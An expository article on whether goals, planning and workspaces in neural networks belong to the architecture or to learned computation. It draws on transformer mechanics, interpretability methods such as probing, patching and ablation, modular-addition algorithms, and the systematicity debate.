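# Architecture or learned computation: where to look when attributing goals, planning, workspaces and agency to neural networks

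## The parts of a neural network and the tools for looking inside

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Before training, its designers choose its architecture, which is the plan of what parts it has, how they connect and what kind of operation each one performs. Training then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each part actually computes. Most large language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer.

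People say that such networks plan, have goals, are agents or contain a "global workspace" (a shared store of limited capacity whose contents many specialised processes can use). A claim like this may rest on the architecture or on learned computation, the procedure that a trained network carries out because of its particular weights.

Two copies of the same transformer, one with random starting weights and one fully trained, have identical wiring but respond differently to the same prompt. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the trained model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "8" as its top output, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its whole vocabulary. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) derives this from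 the way engineers scale the starting weights, and the derivation implies that wider networks start out closer to even. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports a consistent result at the first saved checkpoint of a 125-million-parameter model, where changing the verb in the prompt made no real difference to the next-word prediction for any of 71 verbs.

Whatever the two copies share cannot by itself explain why only one of them answers, or much of what happens inside them. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, replaced the weights inside the layers of trained models with random numbers and followed the internal vectors from layer to layer. In most of the 156 untrained runs, the vectors drifted towards one of two bad extremes, where either the words of a document varied along very few dimensions or one document was hard to tell from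 another. Eight trained models from five architecture families all settled in one small region between those extremes, typically about a tenth of the way through the network.

Architecture alone does affect which inputs a network represents as similar. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), two untrained copies of the same vision architecture with different random weights place mostly the same inputs near each other, with an average overlap of 0.83. After training, a network's overlap with an untrained copy is close to zero.

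### One pass through a transformer

Ordinary software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The network adds information about the token's position. Each position then has one running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel.

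Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. If x(l) is the vector at one position on entering layer l, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP

In the usual arrangement attention adds its result first, and the MLP works on the sum. The contribution of a single head at position i is

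W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · x_j

The matrix W_V extracts information from the vector at each position j. The head uses two more learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, to compute A(i,j), the share of position i's mixture that comes from position j. W_O turns the mixture into a vector that the head adds to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

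| Part | What the design fixes | What training sets | What each input produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one vector of a given length per token | the numbers in those vectors | the starting vectors for this text |
| Attention head | a weighted sum over current and earlier positions | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | the shares A(i,j) and the copied content |
| MLP | matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them | the matrices | what it adds at each position |
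| Residual stream | its length, and the rule that parts add to it | nothing directly | its contents |
| Unembedding | one score per token | W_U | the scores |

The network computes attention shares afresh for every text from weights set in training, though they can be mistaken for fixed wiring. The stream has no weights of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The design therefore gives no single dimension of the stream a meaning.

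### How training changes the weights

The weights of a new transformer are random draws, in a common recipe from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training shows the network real text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. An even spread over 8,192 tokens costs about 9.0 per token, and a probability of one half costs 0.69. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight w, how the loss would change if w rose slightly, and the training program then takes a small step the other way:

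w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w

Here η is the step size. No step adds a layer or a connection. Each Pythia model went through 143,000 such steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. Researchers often use these models because their makers released many intermediate checkpoints.

The data, the objective and the learning rule make up the training regime. The architecture and the training regime together do not fully determine what a network learns. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using five model sizes and ten random starts for each size. Among the smaller models, only some starts ever led to success. All ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

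*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) complicates the comparison between the trained and the untrained copy. Zhong and Andreas froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random values and trained only the embedding and the unembedding. With vectors of length 1,024, these networks reached 100% on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and looking up a value seen earlier in the input. A fully trained LSTM, an older design without attention, reached only 53% on the addition task, so the transformer's wiring explains some of the success. Random weights can evidently hold procedures that a network can use once training finds the right way to encode the inputs.

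The frozen networks did much worse than fully trained ones in some settings. At vector length 16, they scored 1.3% on addition modulo 199, while fully trained networks scored 97.2%. When the task was to memorise arbitrary associations, they stored 4.53% of them, while a fully trained network stored 80.54%. Knowing that spiders have eight legs seems much more like the memorising task than like addition.

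### Activations, directions and circuits

After training, a network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they include the contents of the residual stream. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the corresponding concept is present.

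The architecture provides the unembedding matrix, W_U, and training puts word frequencies into it, though no part of the matrix was designed to hold them. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector d such that W_U · d approximates the logarithm of how often each token occurs in a large body of text. They found one in trained models from four families. In Pythia models, the same fit failed at the start of training but succeeded within a few thousand steps.

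The direction also affects the model's output. The final vector extends further along it after a vague opening such as "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the", so the model relies more on common words when the context gives it little information. Reducing this reliance improved one small Llama model's score on school mathematics problems, while changes of the same size in random directions lowered the score.

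A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together perform an identifiable piece of learned computation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test a proposed circuit. In the example sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the drink, so the right next word is "John". The researchers run the model on the first sentence, but replace the activations on every connection outside the proposed circuit with those from the second. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is enough to perform the task. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, considering only circuits with at most 5% of the connections.

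Some of the heads in this circuit attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The architecture determines where each head is, but not whether it copies names. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits through training and saw individual heads take on such a role and later lose it, while the overall procedure stayed the same.

### Probes, patching and ablation on the spider question

The question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has takes two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page reports that an open model from the Qwen family answers correctly without first writing out any reasoning. The model might go through both steps internally, or it might have learned a direct association between webs and the number eight. We can't tell which from the output alone.

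A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. For example, a researcher could record the vectors at a middle layer for many prompts that hint at spiders and many that hint at other animals, then fit a linear rule that sorts them. If the rule also works on new prompts, information about the animal is present at that layer. But if the spider prompts often mention webs, a rule that merely detects the word "webs" would do well even if the network had inferred nothing. The Anthropic researchers therefore built their probes from prompts that pointed to the same hidden answer through different cues. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another safeguard, the control task, in which researchers give every word a random label and test whether the probe learns those labels too. If it does, the probe may simply be memorising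 words.

Untrained networks are also a good baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, a popular tool for extracting readable features got similar scores on trained and untrained networks.

Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could often read a word's broader category from the activations of the model Qwen3 14B, but changing the directions they had found only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

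Reading tools that need no labelled examples share this limit. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds directions that dispose a model to say a given word. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applied it to a version of the spider prompt in the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifted to words like "legs" and "claws". A two-step procedure would produce this order, though the result is still only a reading.

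Patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and watches the output. The Anthropic team used a narrow variant: they measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" direction and along the "ant" direction, exchanged the two amounts and changed nothing else. The top output changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind brought the matching new answer to the top in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% in the median case. This fits a model that works out the animal before the number, and makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains a little of "6". However, in at least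 three cases out of ten, the swap did not do what a simple two-step account predicts.

The direction of a patch affects what it can show. Suppose the hidden animal in a second prompt is an ant. Copying an activation from the spider run into the ant run tests whether that activation is enough to bring "8" back. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needed the original activation to keep "8". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against confusing the two, since a patch that changes the answer shows one way to control the behaviour, and patching other parts might have worked equally well.

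Patching can also copy values between checkpoints from the same training run. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before a model acquired an ability and replaced the attention shares in up to 16 of its heads with those the same heads computed at the next checkpoint. The probability of the right answer rose sharply. Both checkpoints had the same architecture, and the earlier one had mostly lacked a learned pattern of where to copy from.

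Ablation means removing a part or a direction and checking what fails. To remove a unit-length direction v from an activation h, one subtracts the component of h along v, which leaves h − (h·v)v. The Anthropic team removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Over the widest band of layers, this cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, while the model still classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. That selectivity is important because an ablation that ruins everything shows only that the network is damaged. Since the team removed ten directions at a time, the result shows that the model needs this group of directions for such questions, but not that it needs the "spider" direction in particular.

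### Other network designs

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size, which it updates with the same weights at every step. The LSTM is the classic example, and RWKV is a modern one whose training can run in parallel.

A state-space model such as Mamba also carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but it updates that state by a linear rule. In Mamba, the current token influences how much of the old state the model keeps and how much new information it adds.

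A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output, so it can do more steps of computation without more weights.

Networks with wiring this different can still make similar predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, with six random starts each. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, across both designs and starts. The models were small, at 130 to 169 million parameters, and trained for only 4,000 steps. The comparison covers only outputs, so the three designs may reach similar predictions through quite different circuits.

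## What counts as architecture and what counts as learned computation

An architecture is a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. A property belongs to the architecture if the network has it under every setting, and the architecture excludes the property if the network has it under none. If the network has the property under only some settings, the property depends on the weights, and it counts as learned when training produced those weights.

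A very small network has properties of all three kinds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, which starts again from zero on reaching some number p, much as the hours do on a clock. With p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. One of their designs looks up a vector for each number in a shared table E, adds the two vectors and passes the sum through an MLP:

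output(a, b) = MLP(E_a + E_b)

The order of the two vectors doesn't affect their sum, so every setting of the weights gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. No setting makes the network subtract correctly, because 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 have different answers and the MLP receives the same vector for both. Correct addition depends on the weights. Random weights almost always fail at it, but training can find weights that succeed.

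The same test works on the language models that answer the spider question. With any setting of the weights, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, and a 34-layer model applies no more than 34 layers in one pass. The models answer "8" only with some settings.

Two settings of the weights can produce the same output through different computations, so f has to represent the whole run, including the activations. A learned property may also vary little between training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in several copies of Pythia-14M, each with a different random start. In every copy, the heads' attention began to change after about 1,000 training steps. The architecture allows such heads but doesn't guarantee them, so they are learned even if every run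 develops them.

### Other meanings of "architecture"

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the network's wiring. Some people use it to mean the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated calls. The scaffold may matter to whether the whole system is an agent. Others use it to mean the hardware. Moving a network to a different chip leaves f and θ unchanged apart from small rounding differences, so the chip rarely matters to whether the network plans.

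Cognitive scientists use the word "architecture" for the fixed machinery of a mind. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, borrowed the term from computer hardware and defined it as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". They stressed that behaviour also depends on a person's goals, knowledge and task.

Theorists of cognitive architecture expected the architecture to show most clearly when a person has very little time to respond. In one experiment, people memorise a short list and then say whether a new item was on it. Each extra item on the list adds about 40 milliseconds to the response time. Act*, a theory that describes the mind partly as a set of if-then rules, allows roughly 100 milliseconds for each rule to fire. If Act* is right, people can't be firing one rule per item, so the theory has to explain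 the result by another mechanism, the spread of activation through memory.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test for what belongs to this fixed machinery, which he called the functional architecture. A process belongs to it only if it is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that the person's goals and beliefs cannot influence how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* discusses a related case, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Reasoning about a probability puzzle is different, because a good explanation can change a person's answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn use "architecture" in this cognitive sense in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, where they contrast neural networks with systems that have a "language of thought".

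David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. As Varma (2014) describes them in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, the top level specifies what function a system computes and why, the middle level covers its representations and algorithms, and the bottom level covers the physical implementation. For the small network above, the top level is the sum modulo 59, and the middle level is whatever procedure the network uses to compute it. These levels don't match the split between design and weights. Varma includes weighted links in the basic operators of a neural network architecture, but the design determines only which links exist, while training sets their strengths.

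A learned circuit can be architecture in the cognitive sense. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an addition mechanism that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, uses both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Training built this mechanism, and a copy of the model with random weights would almost certainly lack it. During a conversation, however, its weights are as fixed as the network's wiring. If someone told the model that 6 + 8 = 15 and the mechanism went on working exactly as before, the mechanism would satisfy Pylyshyn's criterion, at least for that belief.

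Computer scientists also sometimes use "architecture" loosely, to include software that runs as if it were part of the hardware. Newell and colleagues mention this usage but keep to the narrow sense themselves. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether planning is "in the architecture".

### What "learned computation" can refer to

The phrase "learned computation" is loose too. A claim about it may concern any of the things in this table.

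| Meaning | What it is | In a network that adds modulo 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers that training leaves behind | the entries of its matrices |
| Algorithm | a procedure one can describe without naming any parts | add two angles, then read off the result |
| Circuit | the parts and connections that carry out the procedure | particular heads and MLP units |
| Representational format | the way the network encodes information | each number as a point on a circle |
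| Activity | what the network computes for one input | the vectors for 40 + 30 |

Any of these can change while another stays the same. Rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, changes the weights but not the procedure. A single algorithm may also run in several places at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes that Llama's addition circuit splits into parallel computations, each ambiguous until the model combines it with the others.

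Models with similar wiring can also use different circuits for the same task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied the task of completing a sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva generated variants of each model by altering only parts outside its circuit, then checked whether they could still tell two models apart by their internal vectors. They scored each pair from 0, if the vectors separated the models cleanly, to 1, if the vectors didn't separate them at all. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, depending on the family, and pairs from different families averaged 0.13.

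### Cases that test the definition

In some designs, several parts of a network must use the same weights. A transformer layer applies one MLP at every position, as *Learning through Internalization* (2026) specifies in its formal description, and a looped transformer reuses a whole block of layers. This sharing is architecture because it holds for every setting of the parameters θ, but the values of the shared weights are learned. If training happened to give two separate layers identical weights, that equality would be learned.

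A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The design fixes how many experts there are and usually how many each token can use. Training sets the weights the router uses to score the experts. Which experts process "webs" in a particular sentence is part of the model's activity on that input, even though it looks as if the network is being rewired for each word.

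Weights can also come from a programmer. RASP is a small programming language whose commands correspond to transformer operations, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into weights. The resulting procedure is not part of the architecture, since the same architecture with other weights would do something else. It is not learned either, because no training takes place, but identifying it still requires looking at the weights, as it does for a learned procedure.

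Hand-built networks are useful because researchers know which procedure each one runs. Sun and Toneva used RASP to build transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their six procedures sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. For each procedure, they produced 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. The average similarity between internal vectors was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures. The same algorithm can therefore run on different architectures and weights, and comparing internal vectors can reveal at least the broad differences between algorithms.

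Training may not find weights that implement an algorithm, even when such weights exist. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) constructs weights that exactly perform one step of a method for working out which variables cause which. The ordinary attention models trained in the paper did not reliably learn to perform that step. More training might change this, but a proof that a transformer can run an algorithm is weak evidence that a given trained transformer does.

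Other properties hold for almost every setting of the weights. For transformers without MLPs, *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a wide enough transformer with random, frozen inner weights can imitate any smaller one with the same number of heads and layers. Only the embedding has to change, and it encodes the smaller network's weights, like a program for a general-purpose computer. By the strict definition this property isn't architectural, because it fails when the inner weights are all zero.

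The required width grows very fast with the number of heads and layers. In this construction, imitating a network with two heads per layer, three layers, vectors of length 128 and heads of size 64 takes vectors of length 2,816. With 12 heads and 12 layers, the same formula gives a length in the thousands of trillions. The result shows that a procedure can be contained almost entirely in the embedding, but it provides little evidence about where procedures are located in practical models.

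A prompt can supply a procedure too. Someone might invent a rule for rearranging letters, give the model three examples and ask it to continue. The weights stay the same, and the rule may never have appeared in training. Training supplied the general ability to pick up a rule and apply it, but the particular rule exists only in the prompt and in the activity the prompt causes. The number sequences that Pythia models learned to continue are a simpler case, since the weights contain a way of copying and not the sequences themselves.

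### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is a good test of these distinctions because researchers can describe complete algorithms for it. Zhong and colleagues compared two single-layer transformers, each with four attention heads and vectors of length 128. They trained both on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers modulo 59, and both then answered the remaining pairs correctly. Model B had ordinary learned attention. In Model A, they replaced every attention share with 1, so that each head added up what it read from the two positions.

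Both models learned to store each number a as a point on several circles:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k differs from circle to circle and sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The arithmetic is easier to follow with p = 12 and k = 1, where each number is 30° from the next. For example, 10 + 3 should give 1. On this circle, 10 is at 300°, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1).

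The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = 0.50

The result is the point at 30°, which stands for 1. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, and its two neighbours score 0.87.

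The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07). This average lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The MLP doubles the angle to 30°, again the position of 1. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

so the right answer gets 0.26 and its neighbours get 0.22. To double an angle, the MLP can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. It needs absolute values for this, which its units compute easily, and it never has to multiply one input by the other.

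Averaging cannot distinguish one pair of opposite numbers from another. On the 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though the answers are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores. Model A makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly when the researchers kept one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

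Model A's scores were part of the evidence that it used the Pizza. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The researchers also measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The Pizza predicts the same response to both, and the similarity was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B. Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by running the MLP on every input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this doesn't explain how the MLP does so.

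The two models differed in architecture, since Model A's attention was constant for every setting of its weights, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show one architecture learning two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a mixture of constant and learned attention. More learned attention made training more likely to produce the Clock, while greater width made it more likely to produce the Pizza.

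A transformer with ordinary attention can still implement the Pizza. If W_Q and W_K are all zeros, each position attends equally to both inputs, and doubling W_V then reproduces Model A's sum. Training can also reach such a solution. After several attempts, training with vectors of length 1,024 and ordinary attention produced a network that met the researchers' criteria for the Pizza. A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of a network with full attention, then faded. We therefore can't tell from a standard transformer's architecture alone whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

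Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clear circles.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only such number with remainders of 3 and 10. The modulus 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors like this. Instead, the networks have units that respond to groups of numbers close together on one circle, and the overlap between groups from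 different circles identifies the answer. The number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus p.

On this view, Clock and Pizza are like two programs that run the same search but store their lists differently. That is a reasonable way to count algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the two models reach their scores by different steps, because procedures that differ in detail often fit the same abstract description.

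Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP's hidden units, including those in the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both models, for the group of units tied to one circle, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc produced by adding pairs of points on a circle.

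Their argument rests on a simple model of a hidden unit, in which its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The units together form the disc if φ and ψ are equal, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if they vary independently. In the network that adds E_a and E_b before the MLP, each unit applies the same weights to both vectors, so φ and ψ have to be equal. The disc therefore follows from the design, provided that the units have this form. Learned attention does not force φ and ψ to be equal, but researchers checked hundreds of trained networks and found that they nearly always were. A network that places the two vectors side by side instead of adding them learned the torus.

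This is good evidence that the two transformers encode the inputs in much the same format at that stage. It weakens the original account of Model B, in which attention has already added the angles before the MLP begins. But the two trained models still respond differently to changes in their inputs, as the 99% and 33% similarity figures show, so their computations as a whole are not the same.

Researchers have not settled on the new account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard trained transformer as using the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found a complicated mixture of all possible frequencies there, because they ordered the numbers in the usual way. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are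 ordered by exponent, the network's embedding needs only a few frequencies, and the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

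## What a fixed design can prove and rule out

A standard transformer can add numbers by more than one procedure, so knowing its design is not enough to tell which one a trained copy uses. Several well-known arguments about neural networks are nevertheless based on their design. One of the oldest is a criticism of these networks for what their design does not guarantee.

### The argument from systematicity

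Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this feature of language and thought systematicity. They contrast it with learning from a phrase book. A traveller could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but nobody knows their native language this way.

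Fodor and Pylyshyn think that this can't be an accident and that a theory of the mind has to explain it. A classical system, which works on structured symbols, offers a simple explanation. It builds the thought that John loves the girl from separate parts for John, loving and the girl, and the rules that allow this arrangement also allow the reverse. In the neural networks of the 1980s, as they describe them, a unit could stand for a whole thought without having any parts that other thoughts could share. A network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". It could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Since people don't have such gaps, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the architecture of thought is not a neural network.

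Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that some networks have no gaps and that neurons could implement a classical system. But in their view, a design that merely permits systematic thought doesn't explain it. A theory must also specify "a mechanism that is able to enforce the stipulation", so that every mind turns out systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could behave perfectly by storing all four in a list, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four and not just three.

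Classical systems don't strictly guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic grammar can contain an extra clause that lets *a*, but never *b*, come first in a relation. But they argue that such a grammar is more complicated and needs some special motive, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". They are claiming that the simplest grammars are systematic, not that all of them are. A neural network might have a comparable default if its design and training together made systematic weights much easier to reach than unsystematic ones.

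Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, proposed putting more structure into the design. His networks have one vector for each thing and another for each role it can play, and they combine the two by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other, which the sign ⊗ stands for:

John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved

Swapping the roles of the same parts produces the opposite thought. But Smolensky agreed that neural networks need this kind of ingenuity to get what classical systems get with almost no extra work.

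### Teaching a transformer to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to get the same result by training alone. They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language. A puzzle contains 14 worked examples and up to 10 questions. In one puzzle, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats whatever comes before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Words change meaning from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising them doesn't help. The network has to work out the meanings from the examples in its input and combine them in new ways.

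Lake and Baroni held one language back from training and tested people and networks on it. The 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic network scored 100% when it always gave its most probable answer and 82.4% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the training answers at roughly the rate people make them.

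Another of their tests gives better evidence that training matters. SCAN is a benchmark in which a network turns instructions such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, training includes a single example of "jump", and the test uses longer instructions that contain the word. A conventionally trained transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while one that had practised on versions of the task in which words kept swapping meanings got 0.22% wrong. Both used standard transformer parts, although the specially trained one read its examples in a somewhat different arrangement. The specially trained transformer still failed every item in a version of SCAN that required longer outputs than those in training.

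Lake and Baroni say these abilities are "not inherent properties of the neural network architecture" and that the data induces them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could agree with that. To meet their challenge, training would have to enforce systematicity, and later tests suggest that it doesn't.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 puzzles that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check their networks during training. Of these, 179 had the same combination of rules as a training puzzle, with only the words and colours changed. On the hardest puzzle, a released network was right 41% of the time and kept treating a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times".

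Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote 100 new questions in the language that Lake and Baroni had used with people. They put each question to the released network with the best record for systematic behaviour, under every assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 of the questions perfectly, 24 some of the time and 25 never. Accuracy also depended on which colours the words meant. On one question, it was 62% when a word that the examples showed only by itself meant green, and 16% when that word meant yellow. Some of the wrong answers to this question fitted another way of grouping the words, but about 30% of all the answers to it fitted no grouping. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a network without rules of length four. It couldn't reliably learn from examples to repeat something four times, though its training included both shorter and longer rules.

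Lake and Baroni had already said that they didn't expect success on kinds of puzzles absent from training, and some of these failures are of that kind. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure on familiar kinds of rule. The researchers trained a new copy of the transformer and tested it on two of them: f, which reverses the order of its inputs, and g, which keeps it. The network reproduced every worked example and correctly answered every question that used f three times. But it got every question with the pattern f, g, f wrong, and about 80% of its answers to those were what f, f, f would have given. The researchers then posed the inner part of each question by itself, and separately asked the network to apply the outer rule to the correct inner result. It got both parts right 98.8%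 of the time.

Nobody knows how people would do on these questions. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that researchers should hold networks and people to the same empirical standards, since people also combine ideas imperfectly. They note that large language models rarely show the patchy understanding that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. Even for GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They agree that better architectures alone did not solve the problem and credit scale and training for much of the progress.

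Neither a standard transformer's design nor Lake and Baroni's training guarantees systematicity, but we can infer little from this about how systematic any particular network is. Lake and Baroni's network handled a wide range of new puzzles. Its design allows both success and failure, so the reason it succeeded must lie in its weights.

### The argument that weights are too complicated to explain

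Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can use under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and can understand every line. But the trained network has millions of weights, and even its makers can't explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that skill in a complicated world probably can't have one. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Much everyday knowledge also consists of separate facts, such as that balloons contain rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and a network with this knowledge has to store it. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers couldn't readily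 compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and nobody could make sense of the compressed versions either. By contrast, a few pages are enough to describe a network's architecture, loss and learning rule.

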